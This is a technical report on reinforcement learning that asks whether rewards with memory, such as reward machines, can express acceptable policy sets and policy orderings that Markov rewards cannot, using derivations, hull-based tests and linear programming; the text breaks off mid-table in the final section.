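# Whether a reward with memory can express acceptable policy sets and policy orderings

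## Tasks stated as policies, and rewards with and without memory

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the agent receives after every step. A designer sets the agent's task by choosing the reward function, the rule that produces these numbers. In most of the field, the reward depends on the environment's current state, the agent's action and the state that follows, but not on anything that happened earlier. Researchers call this a Markov reward.

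Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". Testing this idea, called the reward hypothesis, requires stating tasks without mentioning reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) stated tasks directly as behavior, for instance as a list of good policies or a ranking of policies, and asked whether a Markov reward could express them. They found that no Markov reward can express some of these tasks. A reward that also depends on the past can express some of the tasks that a Markov reward cannot, but others remain inexpressible for reasons unrelated to memory.

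The distinction between task and reward matters throughout this report. Abel and Ho (2026) compare reward to the written form of a language in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank the policies in the same order.

### An environment with two states

Here, an environment (technically, a controlled Markov process) consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a start state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It does not include the reward.

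A very small environment is enough for most purposes. It has two states, s0 and s1, and two actions, a1 and a2. Both actions move the agent from s0 to s1 and from s1 to s0, so the agent alternates between the states forever and chooses only which action to take at each step. It starts in s0, and the arithmetic uses γ = 1/2.

A memoryless policy picks an action, or a probability for each action, based only on the current state. It is deterministic if it picks a single action in each state, and this environment has four deterministic memoryless policies. The policy π12 takes a1 in s0 and a2 in s1, and π11, π21 and π22 are named the same way. A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions. For example, π12 produces the infinite trajectory s0, a1, s1, a2, s0, a1, and so on.

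The discounted value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, each weighted by how late it comes:

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the agent begins in the start state. There is a second way to compute the same number. The occupancy measure of a policy, ρ(s, a), is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. In the example the agent is in s0 at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, which gives a total weight of 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. It is in s1 at the odd steps, with total weight 1/2 + 1/8 + … = 2/3.

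| Policy | (s0, a1) | (s0, a2) | (s1, a1) | (s1, a2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π11 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| π12 | 4/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| π21 | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| π22 | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Under a Markov reward R, a policy's value is the sum of R(s, a)·ρ(s, a) over all state-action pairs, which Abel and colleagues write as a dot product. (If the reward also depends on the next state, R(s, a) is its average over next states.) For example, π12 has value 4/3·R(s0, a1) + 2/3·R(s1, a2). The value therefore depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure ρ.

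The trajectory distribution, which is the probability that a policy gives to each possible trajectory, holds more information than the occupancy measure. For example, suppose one agent tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between a1 and a2, while another tosses a coin once at the start and then follows either π12 or π21 forever. Both have occupancy 2/3 for each action in s0 and 1/3 for each action in s1, so every Markov reward gives them equal value. Their trajectory distributions differ, because the first agent repeats its previous action half the time and the second never does. The second agent is not memoryless, since it has to remember its coin toss. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) proved in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that two memoryless policies have the same occupancy measure exactly when they have the same trajectory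 distribution.

### What it means for a reward to realize a task

The simplest kind of task in Abel and colleagues' framework is an acceptable policy set, which they abbreviate as SOAP (for "set of acceptable policies"). It is a non-empty set of deterministic memoryless policies that count as good, while all others count as bad. The more familiar task, a single optimal policy, is the special case where the set has one member.

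A reward realizes the task if the policies' values under that reward, measured from the start state, respect the division into acceptable and unacceptable policies. Abel and colleagues allow two readings of "respect". Under the equal criterion, all acceptable policies must have exactly the same value, and every other policy must have a lower one. Under the range criterion, every acceptable policy must have a higher value than every unacceptable one, but the acceptable policies may differ in value.

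In the two-state environment, a reward can express some tasks under the range criterion but not under the equal criterion. Suppose every policy is acceptable except π22, which always takes a2. A reward of 1 for a1 and 0 for a2, in either state, gives π11 a value of 2, π12 a value of 4/3, π21 a value of 2/3 and π22 a value of 0, which meets the range criterion. No reward can meet the equal criterion. If π11 and π12 tie, then a1 and a2 must earn the same in s1, because the policies differ only there. If π11 and π21 tie, the two actions must also earn the same in s0. But then π22 ties with the acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues use this task to show that the range criterion is strictly easier to satisfy, though they treat the equal criterion as the standard one.

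A policy ordering specifies a task in more detail than an acceptable policy set. The designer ranks deterministic policies, possibly leaving some pairs unranked, and a reward realizes the ordering if the start-state values agree with every comparison she made, including ties. An acceptable policy set under the equal criterion is a policy ordering with two levels. The framework also includes orderings of trajectories of a fixed length N, which a reward realizes if the discounted returns over those N steps fall in the required order.

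The central negative result, Theorem 4.1 of the 2021 paper, is that for each of these task types, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can realize. The proof uses a single task, in which the agent must choose a different action in each of two states.

This is only a claim that such pairs exist. It can't be extended to every finite environment, as a short derivation shows. In an environment with a single state, each deterministic policy is one action repeated forever, so a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the others realizes any acceptable set, under either criterion. Abel and Ho's informal version of the theorem, that every finite environment has an acceptable policy set that no Markov reward expresses, is therefore false as stated.

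These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Value is linear in the reward, so each comparison between two policies is a linear inequality in the unknown entries of R. Abel and colleagues use this to give polynomial-time algorithms, based on linear programming, that either find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. They ran one of these algorithms on random acceptable sets, 200 for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets were inexpressible. The expressible share was clearly higher under the range criterion, and it fell as the policies in the set became less alike.

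The framework rests on six assumptions, which Abel and colleagues list themselves:

- The reward is Markov and deterministic.
- The policies under comparison are deterministic (and, by the definition above, memoryless).
- The environment is finite.
- The discount factor belongs to the environment, so the designer cannot adjust it to suit the task.
- Only the final ranking counts. Whether the reward makes learning fast or slow does not.
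- Value from the start state, or return in the case of trajectories, decides whether the reward realizes the task.

They also take the states and actions as given, which is partly why they set history-based reward aside. Some of these restrictions are milder than they look. A task that starts from a random state reduces to one with a fixed start state, since one can add a new start state from which every action leads to the desired distribution. Abel and colleagues note that many of the inexpressible tasks remain inexpressible if good policies must beat bad ones from every state. The restriction to deterministic policies is more serious because it makes the list of policies finite and excludes any task that requires the agent to randomize.

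### Putting memory into the reward

The idea of letting reward depend on the past is much older than this debate. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) trace the first study of such rewards to *Rewarding Behaviors*, a paper on automated planning by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996). Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove give the example of a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it beforehand. The state "coffee has just arrived" does not record whether anyone asked, so they made the reward at each step a function of the whole sequence of states up to that step. They kept the usual objective, the expected discounted sum of rewards.

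The standard methods for computing optimal policies assume Markov rewards, but with a history-based reward the best action may depend on the history too. Bacchus and colleagues proposed enlarging the state, so that each new state consists of an old state plus a label recording whatever part of the past still matters for reward. Their definition requires the enlarged process to have the same transition probabilities as the original and to give the same reward at every step of corresponding trajectories. The reward is then Markov in the enlarged process, and corresponding policies have equal value.

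Working out the labels by hand takes some ingenuity, so they automated it. The designer writes each rewarded pattern as a formula in a temporal logic that refers only to the past ("the goal holds now, and at some earlier time there was a request") and attaches a number to it, and an algorithm constructs the labels. The number of labels needed varies a great deal. A reward for having reached a goal at some point needs one extra bit, while a reward that depends on whether some condition held exactly n steps ago needs up to 2ⁿ labels for each original state, because the process has to record whether the condition held at each of the last n steps.

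Reward machines are the form of this idea in common use now. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, refine a definition that they had first put forward in 2018. A reward machine is a finite automaton with these parts:

- a finite set U of machine states, with a start state u₀ in it;
- a set F of terminal states, which is empty if the task never ends;
- a transition function δᵤ, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the events that have just occurred;
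- a reward function δᵣ, which assigns to each machine state u an ordinary Markov reward function.

At each step the agent takes an action a and the environment moves from s to s′. A labelling function turns this transition into a set of events, such as "picked up coffee" or "broke a vase". Each machine state u has a reward function, and the agent receives the reward that the current state's function gives for (s, a, s′). The machine then moves to its next state. Coffee delivery needs only two machine states, one before the pickup and one after, and the agent is rewarded for reaching the office only in the second. A machine with one state is a Markov reward.

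The details differ between papers. Subramani and colleagues drop the events and let the machine read transitions directly. *RM-VLM* (2026), on building reward machines from task descriptions in plain language, attaches a number to each move between machine states. The labelling matters most for what a reward can express, because a reward cannot depend on an event that has no label. Corazza and colleagues mention an option that removes this limit, which is a labelling function that returns the whole transition. They also consider machines with noisy rewards, but noise does not expand what a reward can express, since value is an expectation and only the average reward affects it.

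Combining the machine with the environment recovers a Markov reward. The states of the augmented environment are pairs (s, u). Under action a, the probability of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) is the original probability of moving from s to s′ if δᵤ gives u′ as the next machine state, and zero otherwise. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that every policy on these pairs has the same expected discounted return as in the original environment with the machine attached.

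A derivation on the two-state environment shows that a reward with one bit of memory can realize a policy ordering that no Markov reward can. The machine starts in u₀ and moves permanently to u₁ the first time the agent takes a2. In u₀, a1 earns 1 and a2 earns 0; in u₁, both actions earn 0. The augmented environment has four states. The policy π11 never triggers the switch and has value 2. The policy π12 earns 1 at step 0, switches the machine at step 1 and earns nothing more, so its value is 1. The other two policies take a2 at once and have value 0. The resulting ordering puts π11 above π12, and π12 above π21 and π22, which tie. A Markov reward cannot realize this ordering because a tie between π21 and π22 forces the two actions to earn the same in s1, and then π11 and π12 would also tie.

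All four policies in this calculation ignore the machine's state, u. The state affects their rewards but not their actions, so the task still compares the same four memoryless policies. Letting the agent see u would give it more policies to choose from, but that is a separate decision from giving the reward a memory.

### Three rewards that share a name

People use "history-based" or "non-Markovian" to mean at least three different things, and an impossibility proof for one does not necessarily apply to the others.

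The simplest reward with memory is the reward machine, a finite automaton with discounted reward. Its memory has a fixed size, so it can only distinguish histories by patterns that regular expressions can describe, and cannot, for example, keep an unlimited count of visits to a state. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends reward machines with a richer monitoring language for tasks beyond this limit.

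Unlimited history with discounted reward removes the limit on how much of the past the reward can depend on. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that rewards can then express any function u that assigns a number to each finite history. If the reward for each step is the amount by which that step changes u, the rewards add up to u, apart from a constant. With a discount factor γ, dividing the reward at step t by γᵗ cancels the discounting. The paper also notes that such a reward generally requires a complete record of the past.

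For many purposes, the extra memory of a history-based reward adds little to what a finite automaton can express. Suppose a history-based reward never exceeds M in absolute value and ranks finitely many policies, and let g be the smallest nonzero difference between their values. A finite automaton can store the first n steps, output the same rewards during those steps, and output zero afterwards. This changes each policy's value by at most γⁿM/(1−γ). If n is large enough to make this bound less than g/2, every strict comparison is preserved. With γ = 1/2, M = 1 and g = 0.1, six steps are enough. Truncation may break ties, so the argument covers the range criterion but not the equal criterion.

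The most permissive of the three uses an arbitrary function f that assigns a number to each complete infinite trajectory. The value of a policy is the expectation of f, and there need not be any step-by-step reward. Subramani and colleagues include this among the 17 ways of specifying objectives they compare.

It is easy to suppose that unlimited memory already covers such scores. It does not. In the two-state environment, let the score be 1 if the agent takes a2 infinitely often and 0 otherwise, and suppose that some history-based reward had discounted sums equal to this score on every trajectory. Let the agent take a1 repeatedly. If it did so forever the sum would have to come to 0, so at some point the running total is below 1/3. Now let it take a2 repeatedly; by the same reasoning the total at some point exceeds 2/3. Switch back to a1, and so on without end. On the resulting trajectory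 the running total never settles, so the sum does not exist, which contradicts the assumption. (This too is a derivation. It holds even for rewards of unlimited size.)

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) ranks reward machines below linear temporal logic, a language for true-or-false statements about infinite sequences, on the grounds that reward machines cannot express specifications over an infinite sequence. That seems fair as a comparison of the trajectory properties each can describe, but it goes too far as a comparison of policy orderings, because a formula can only be true or false of a trajectory. Subramani and colleagues show that in a deterministic environment no such formula can strictly rank even three deterministic policies, which an ordinary Markov reward often can. They also work with random policies throughout and let the designer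 choose the discount factor, so their results need checking before they are applied to the 2021 framework.

One task that Markov rewards cannot express is to circle a block in a grid world, in either direction. Abel and colleagues explain that whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the agent was already going. In another such task, the designer prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Theorem 4.1 covers both kinds of task, but the reward's lack of memory seems to explain only the first failure. Which of the known impossibility results come from this lack of memory?

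## A test for whether memory can help

Abel and colleagues raise this question in an appendix and leave it open. For a finite list of policies, it can be answered with linear algebra. The test below and its consequences are derived here, except where a paper is cited.

### Value is linear in the policy's behavior

Under a Markov reward, a policy's value is the sum of R(s, a)·ρ(s, a) over all state-action pairs. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, split this calculation into two steps. The environment first maps each policy to a list of numbers, its occupancy measure ρ, and the reward then applies a linear function to that list. The designer chooses the linear function but cannot change the occupancy measures.

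Any linear relation among the occupancy measures therefore also holds among the values, whatever the reward. In the two-state environment, ρ11 − ρ12 and ρ21 − ρ22 both equal (0, 0, 2/3, −2/3), so under every Markov reward, the value of π11 minus that of π12 must equal the value of π21 minus that of π22. This is why no Markov reward can express the ordering in the reward-machine example.

A history-based reward also makes value linear, but in a longer list. Let h be a history, meaning the states and actions up to some step t(h), let P(h) be the probability that the policy produces it, and let r(h) be the reward paid at that point. Then

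V(π) = Σ γ^t(h) · r(h) · P(h), summed over all histories h.

The probabilities P(h) make up the trajectory distribution, which the occupancy measure summarizes. Each value ρ(s, a) is the sum of the discounted probabilities of all histories that end with action a in state s. This sum discards the information about what happened before the last step.

A mixture of policies picks one policy at random at the start and follows it forever. Its occupancy measure and trajectory distribution are weighted averages of those of its members. Two mixtures with the same trajectory distribution must have the same occupancy measure, but mixtures can share an occupancy measure and still differ in trajectory distribution. Memory could help in those cases. The theorem by Subramani and colleagues on occupancy measures and trajectory distributions covers single memoryless policies, two of which have the same occupancy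 measure exactly when they have the same trajectory distribution. Comparing pairs of memoryless policies will therefore never reveal a case where memory matters, so one has to compare mixtures.

### The test

For a finite list of good policies and a finite list of bad ones, the convex hull of each list is the set of occupancy measures of all mixtures of its policies. A Markov reward can meet the range criterion exactly when the two hulls have no point in common.

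Suppose a good mixture and a bad mixture share an occupancy measure. Every Markov reward then gives them the same value. The good mixture's value is at least that of the worst good policy, and the bad mixture's value is at most that of the best bad policy, so some bad policy does at least as well as some good one. Now suppose no good mixture shares an occupancy measure with a bad one. The occupancy measures of the good mixtures and those of the bad mixtures then form two closed, bounded convex sets that do not meet. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat boundary can be drawn between them with a gap on either side. The direction perpendicular to this boundary is a list with one number for each state-action pair, which is a reward function. Under that reward (with the right sign), every good policy has a higher value than every bad one.

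The test for the equal criterion uses the affine hull of the good policies, which is the set of all weighted sums of their occupancy measures whose weights add up to 1, with negative weights allowed. A Markov reward can meet the equal criterion exactly when no mixture of bad policies lies in this hull. If all good policies have value c, so does every point of the hull, because the weights add up to 1. A mixture of bad policies is worth less than c, because each of its members is, so it can't lie in the hull. Conversely, if no bad mixture lies in the hull, a hyperplane separates the two sets. The hull extends without end in every direction it contains, so a linear function that stays on one side of a boundary over the whole hull must be constant on it. All good policies then have the same value, as the criterion requires.

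The task of accepting every policy except π22 shows the difference. In this task, ρ22 = ρ12 + ρ21 − ρ11. The weights 1, 1 and −1 sum to 1, so the bad policy lies in the affine hull of the good ones and no Markov reward meets the equal criterion. The bad policy lies outside their convex hull, so a Markov reward can meet the range criterion. Both results agree with the direct calculation in the previous section.

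For rewards with memory, the same two tests apply with trajectory distributions in place of occupancy measures. The four policies of the example produce four different trajectories, so no weighted sum of three of their trajectory distributions gives the fourth. The equal criterion is therefore achievable. One reward that achieves it is −1 at step 1 if the agent has taken a2 at both step 0 and step 1, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1/2, π22 has value −1/2 and the other three policies have value 0.

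Memory helps exactly when the sets overlap in occupancy measures but not in trajectory distributions. If they also overlap in trajectory distributions, no amount of memory helps.

A similar test for policy orderings uses differences between the policies' lists. Each strict comparison gives the better policy's list minus the worse one's, and each tie gives one policy's list minus the other's. The ordering is realizable exactly when no weighted average of the strict differences is a linear combination of the tie differences. If there are no ties, the condition is that no weighted average of the strict differences is zero. The proof is the same separation argument.

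Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved the convex-hull condition for Markov rewards, using a 1965 theorem by Olvi Mangasarian on separating two sets of points. Miura's lists may include random policies and need not cover every policy in the environment. The paper first defines success as making every good policy optimal, but its condition is for the weaker requirement that some threshold exists which every good policy reaches and every bad policy misses. For finite lists this is the range criterion, and Miura notes in a footnote that the two definitions differ. Skalse and Abate nevertheless summarize the result as a necessary and sufficient condition for optimality, which instead requires the affine-hull test. The task with three acceptable policies is a counterexample to their summary, because it passes the convex-hull test but no Markov reward makes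 all three policies optimal without also making π22 optimal.

Miura also observes that the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy is a corner of the set of all occupancy measures, so it is never a mixture of other points. (Miura uses this for rewards with several dimensions.) A task with one acceptable deterministic policy therefore always passes the test, unless a bad policy has exactly the same occupancy measure. This makes single optimal policies a poor place to look for the limits of Markov reward. Skalse and Abate reach a similar conclusion, which is one reason they study policy orderings.

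Bowling and colleagues make nearly the same distinction using axioms about preferences. A history-based reward can always express preferences over distributions of histories that satisfy the four classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which says that putting the same transition before two outcomes must scale the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on the transition. The classical axioms make value linear in the probabilities of histories, and the fifth makes it linear in the shorter list as well.

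### How much memory is enough

In a deterministic environment with a fixed start state, the test shows that a reward with memory can realize any ordering of deterministic memoryless policies, as long as the ordering is consistent and does not rank one policy above another with the same trajectory. The reward only has to remember the first |S| steps, where |S| is the number of states.

The reason is that two such policies with different trajectories visit the same states until they first take different actions. The state where they differ must be new, because if the agent had been there before, both policies would have taken the same action then and, having no memory, would do so again. The earlier states must also be distinct from one another, since otherwise the agent would be in a loop and would never reach a new state. The difference therefore appears within the first |S| steps. The reward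 can be zero until the last of these steps and then equal the number the designer has assigned to the trajectory, divided by γ^(|S|−1) to cancel the discounting.

A reward machine can do this by branching on each action. With four states and three actions, it needs 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 machine states to follow the actions, plus one for everything afterwards. Often far fewer are enough, as in the previous section, where the machine had two.

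In environments with chance, different policies can produce overlapping sets of trajectories, so this argument no longer works. But for any finite list of policies, some finite memory is still as expressive as unlimited memory. The values of k policies form a list of k numbers, and the lists that rewards given in the first n steps can produce form a linear subspace of the k-dimensional space of all lists. Increasing n never shrinks this subspace, and its dimension is a whole number no greater than k, so beyond some horizon the subspace stays the same. A discounted reward with unlimited memory can't produce any list outside it.

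The truncation argument in the previous section could break ties, so it covered only the range criterion. This one preserves ties, so it also covers the equal criterion and policy orderings. It extends to an arbitrary score f on infinite trajectories, provided that its expectations exist, because any linear relation among the trajectory distributions also holds among the expectations of f. The earlier example of a score that no discounted reward can reproduce required a match on every trajectory, which is a much stronger requirement than ranking a finite list of policies. For these tasks, the limit on counting that Toro Icarte and colleagues note for reward machines is not an obstacle.

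For memoryless policies, an old result about Markov chains with labelled states or transitions also bounds the horizon. Two such chains are trace equivalent if they give every sequence of labels the same probability. *Minimising the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2024) recounts that Marcel-Paul Schützenberger's work on weighted automata already contains a polynomial-time method for deciding trace equivalence by linear algebra. In a chain with n states, it is enough to check sequences of length at most n, a fact that *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains* (2026) uses in one of its proofs. To apply this here, we make one copy of the environment for each of the k policies and label each transition with its state, action and next state, which gives a combined chain with k·|S| states. The same linear algebra works for mixtures, so histories of k·|S| steps are always enough.

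That bound is finite but can be large. An environment with four states and three actions has 3⁴ = 81 deterministic memoryless policies, which gives a horizon of 324 steps. The number of histories grows exponentially. From a fixed start state, up to 3·12^(n−1) histories can end with the nth action, which is 5,184 for n = 4 and about 9 million for n = 7. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) gives the growth from naively expanding the state into a history of length H as O((|S| + |A|)^H), for |S| states and |A| actions. The paper combines objectives with different discount factors, and it avoids this growth by adding just one number per objective to the state.

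Deterministic memoryless policies allow a similar reduction. Such a policy can produce a given history only if it agrees with every action in it. All the policies that agree produce that history with the same probability, because the only remaining randomness is in the environment. So all we can learn about the policy from a history is which action the agent took in each state it visited. A machine can record just these actions, with a blank for each state in which the agent has not yet acted, without losing useful information. It needs at most (|A| + 1)^|S| machine states, or 256 for an environment with four states and three actions.

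The designer sets a reward for the first time the record takes a particular form. Every policy that agrees with that record earns the reward with the same probability and the same delays, and other policies never earn it. If the agent has some chance, under every deterministic policy, of visiting all the states in a single trajectory, then the completed record identifies the policy, and the designer can give each policy any value. In such an environment, a reward with memory can express every acceptable set and every consistent ordering of deterministic policies. Overlaps can remain only where some states are unreachable, or where no single trajectory passes through all the states that matter.

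### Finding a reward by linear programming

The hull conditions say whether a reward exists. In practice one would find it, or rule it out, with the linear program that Abel and colleagues designed for Markov rewards. For acceptable policy sets under the equal criterion, it works like this:

1. List the "fringe", which is every unacceptable policy that differs from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
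2. Compute the occupancy measures of the acceptable policies and of the fringe.
3. Treat the entries of the reward function as unknowns. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and require each fringe policy to fall short of it by at least ε.
4. Make ε as large as possible. If the maximum is positive, return the reward. Otherwise no Markov reward realizes the task.

Linear programs can't handle strict inequalities, so the margin ε is used to replace them with non-strict ones. The rewards also need a bound, since doubling every reward doubles the margin. For the range criterion, the program drops the constraints that require ties and compares every acceptable policy with every fringe policy.

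Checking only the fringe keeps the program small. The number of bad policies can grow exponentially with the number of states, but each acceptable policy has only |S|·(|A| − 1) one-step neighbors, or 8 with four states and three actions. (The paper's count omits the factor |S|, but the program's size is polynomial either way.) The fringe is enough because of the policy improvement theorem. Under a Markov reward, changing the action in one state at a time can turn any policy into an optimal one without ever lowering its value. The optimal policy has to be acceptable, so the path to it from a bad policy must include a fringe policy that is at least as good as the bad one.

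The method depends on letting rewards take any real value. When the designer must pick rewards from a finite set, such as 0 and 1, the corresponding problem for policy orderings is NP-hard. The method extends easily to several environments with the same states and actions, because one can pool their constraints.

Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can be expressible in each of two environments separately without any single reward expressing it in both. In their example, the agent should take a1 in one state and a2 in the other. In the first environment, a1 keeps the agent in the same state and a2 switches it to the other. In the second, the effects are reversed. The proof assumes, as they state, that the reward depends only on the state. If the reward may also depend on the action, a reward of 1 for the right action in each state works in both environments without memory. However,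 they suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on the action.

Rerunning the program with memory means replacing the occupancy measures with discounted probabilities of histories and solving for one reward per history. For deterministic policies, one unknown per record of actions is enough. The program must also compare the acceptable policies with all the others, not just the fringe, because under a history-based reward a memoryless policy can be better than all its one-step neighbors and still not be the best. In the two-state environment, if only π11 is acceptable, the fringe is π12 and π21. A reward at step 1 of 1 if the agent has taken a1 twice, 2 if it has taken a2 twice and 0 otherwise gives π11 a value of 1/2 and both fringe policies a value of 0. A program that checked only the fringe would accept this reward even though π22 has a value of 1. Comparing against every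 policy is easy with 81 policies, but the number of policies rises exponentially with the number of states.

### How often Markov rewards fail

Abel and colleagues used this linear program in their experiment on random acceptable sets, with 200 sets for each data point. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly drawn transition probabilities, and each set contained two policies. They varied the number of actions, the number of states, the discount factor, the size of the set, the randomness of the transitions and the "spread" of the set.

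Spread measures how much the acceptable policies differ from one another. To produce a set, the experimenters picked a reference policy and made variants of it. For each variant, they tossed a weighted coin in each state to decide whether to replace the action with a random one. With a weight of zero, the set contains only the reference policy. The most striking trend in the data was that sets with more spread were harder to express. Larger sets were also harder to express. Abel and colleagues warn that such trends may depend on the environments they chose.

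The effect of spread is what we would expect from the linear structure. Suppose two policies are both optimal under a Markov reward and differ in d states, all of which the agent can reach under any policy. Then any policy that follows one of them in some of these states and the other in the rest is also optimal. There are 2^d − 2 of these hybrids, and under the equal criterion each must be acceptable. If the two policies differ in all four states, 14 other policies must also be acceptable.

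The reported gap in favor of the range criterion is harder to explain, because the two criteria are equivalent for sets of two deterministic policies. Suppose a Markov reward puts two policies above all the rest. If one of them can be improved, changing its action in some single state improves it without lowering its start-state value, so the result must be the other acceptable policy. If neither can be improved, any hybrid that follows one policy in some states and the other elsewhere is equally good, so no such hybrid can exist. Either way, the two policies differ in exactly one state. A new reward can then give 0 for any action that either policy takes in the current state and −1 for any other action. The two policies tie at 0 and every other policy is worse, because a policy that avoided the penalty would behave just like one of the two, and the range criterion already rules out such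 a policy.

The gap must therefore come from larger sets. The paper's appendix is unclear about set size, since it gives two as the default but also describes drawing the size at random. By the same argument, Markov rewards can express at most a tenth of all pairs at the default size under either criterion, because each of the 81 policies has 8 one-step neighbors among the 80 others.

Nobody appears to have published a version of this experiment in which the reward has memory, but the outcome can be worked out in advance for most of the settings. Abel and colleagues drew the transition probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random probabilities. If they used these draws directly, every state can follow every other with positive probability, whatever the agent does. A complete record of the agent's actions then identifies its policy, so a reward with memory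 can express all 200 sets in these settings, under both criteria. The exceptions would be at the deterministic end of the sweep over randomness, where some policies may differ only in states that the agent never reaches.

It would therefore be more interesting to measure the margin, the difference in value between a good policy and a bad one, than to count expressible sets again. The Dirichlet setting that Abel and colleagues used tends to make some transitions very unlikely, and a reward that depends on a complete record may not arrive until one of them occurs. If the rewards are bounded, the margin could then be too small for a learning agent to detect.

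## Choosing a different action in each of two alternating states

The task behind Theorem 4.1 requires the agent to take a different action in each of two states. It is the best-known task that no Markov reward can express. In the two-state environment, π12 and π21 are acceptable, while π11 and π22 are not. Abel and colleagues compare this set to XOR ("exclusive or"), the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Calculations below without a cited source are derivations.

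The transitions matter because memory can only help if the agent visits both states. Abel and colleagues also describe the task using two-step trajectories. The good ones are (s0, a1), (s1, a2) and (s0, a2), (s1, a1), and the bad ones repeat an action. In all four, the second state is s1, so both actions lead from s0 to s1. Subramani and colleagues state that in their adaptation of the task, both actions also lead from s1 back to s0. Their agent starts in each state with probability 1/2, which makes little difference.

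### Why a Markov reward fails

With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's visits to s0 have a total weight of 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + … = 1/0.19, or about 5.26. Its visits to s1 have a total weight of 0.9/0.19, or about 4.74. The occupancy measures are:

| Policy | Acceptable | (s0, a1) | (s0, a2) | (s1, a1) | (s1, a2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π12 | yes | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |
| π21 | yes | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 |
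| π11 | no | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| π22 | no | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 |

The two acceptable rows add up to (5.26, 5.26, 4.74, 4.74), and so do the two unacceptable rows. The relation from the previous section, ρ11 + ρ22 = ρ12 + ρ21, therefore holds here too, and every Markov reward gives

V(π11) + V(π22) = V(π12) + V(π21).

If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the right side would be larger than the left. The task therefore fails under the range criterion as well as the equal criterion. In terms of the separation test, an even mixture of the acceptable policies has the same occupancy measure as an even mixture of the unacceptable ones.

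The two-step version fails for the same reason. The returns of the two good trajectories add up to R(s0, a1) + R(s0, a2) + 0.9·R(s1, a1) + 0.9·R(s1, a2), and so do the returns of the two bad trajectories.

Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a set of memoryless policies, including random ones, is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward exactly when one can describe it by listing the allowed actions separately for each state. Given such lists, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly the policies in the set optimal. Conversely, all optimal policies agree on how much each action is worth when the agent behaves optimally afterwards, so the allowed actions in a state are the ones worth the most. In the XOR task, both states would need both actions on their lists, so all four policies would be optimal.

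In the two-state environment, a Markov reward can express 9 of the 15 non-empty sets of deterministic policies under the equal criterion, because each state has three possible lists of allowed actions (a1, a2 or both) and 3 × 3 = 9. The other six are the XOR set, its mirror image {π11, π22} and the four sets with three members. Under the range criterion, a Markov reward can also express the sets with three members, but not the XOR set or its mirror image.

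A Markov reward can express a smaller share of rankings, only eight of the 24 ways to rank the four policies without ties. The best and worst policies must be on the same side of the equation above, so they are either π11 and π22 or π12 and π21.

### Changing the transitions or the discount factor

So far the designer has had to take the environment as given. Abel and colleagues conclude in Proposition 4.2 that letting her change it doesn't help, because the XOR task stays inexpressible for every choice of transition probabilities and for every choice of discount factor. They assert this in their proof without a calculation.

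The weights of the two states, 1/(1−γ²) and γ/(1−γ²), depend on the discount factor γ, but the two sums of occupancy measures match whatever these weights are.

Suppose the transitions change so that taking a2 in s0 leaves the agent in s0 half the time. Policies that take a2 there now have a total weight of 6.90 in s0 and 3.10 in s1, while the other two policies keep their old weights. The sums ρ11 + ρ22 and ρ12 + ρ21 are no longer equal. But mixing π12 and π21 with weights of about 0.40 and 0.60 gives the same occupancy measure as mixing π11 and π22 with those weights, so the task still fails the test.

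As the previous section showed, two deterministic policies that a Markov reward puts above all others must differ in exactly one state. π12 and π21 differ in both states, so no Markov reward can put them above all others. This argument does not depend on the transitions or the discount factor, so the designer could not fix the problem even by changing both together. This is slightly stronger than Proposition 4.2, which covers changing only one at a time.

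### A machine that stores the last action

In s1, the right action depends on what the agent did in s0. A reward that depends only on the current step can't take this into account, but it takes very little memory to do so. In their Proposition B.31, Subramani and colleagues construct a reward machine that makes π12 and π21 tie above π11 and π22, which also tie. It has three states:

| Machine state | Last action | Reward for a1 | Reward for a2 |
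|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | none yet | 0 | 0 |
| u₁ | a1 | 0 | 1 |
| u₂ | a2 | 1 | 0 |

After every step the machine moves to u₁ if the agent took a1 and to u₂ if it took a2. It therefore pays 1 whenever the agent's action differs from the one before. These are the first four steps of each policy, starting from s0:

| Step | State | π12 | π21 | π11 | π22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
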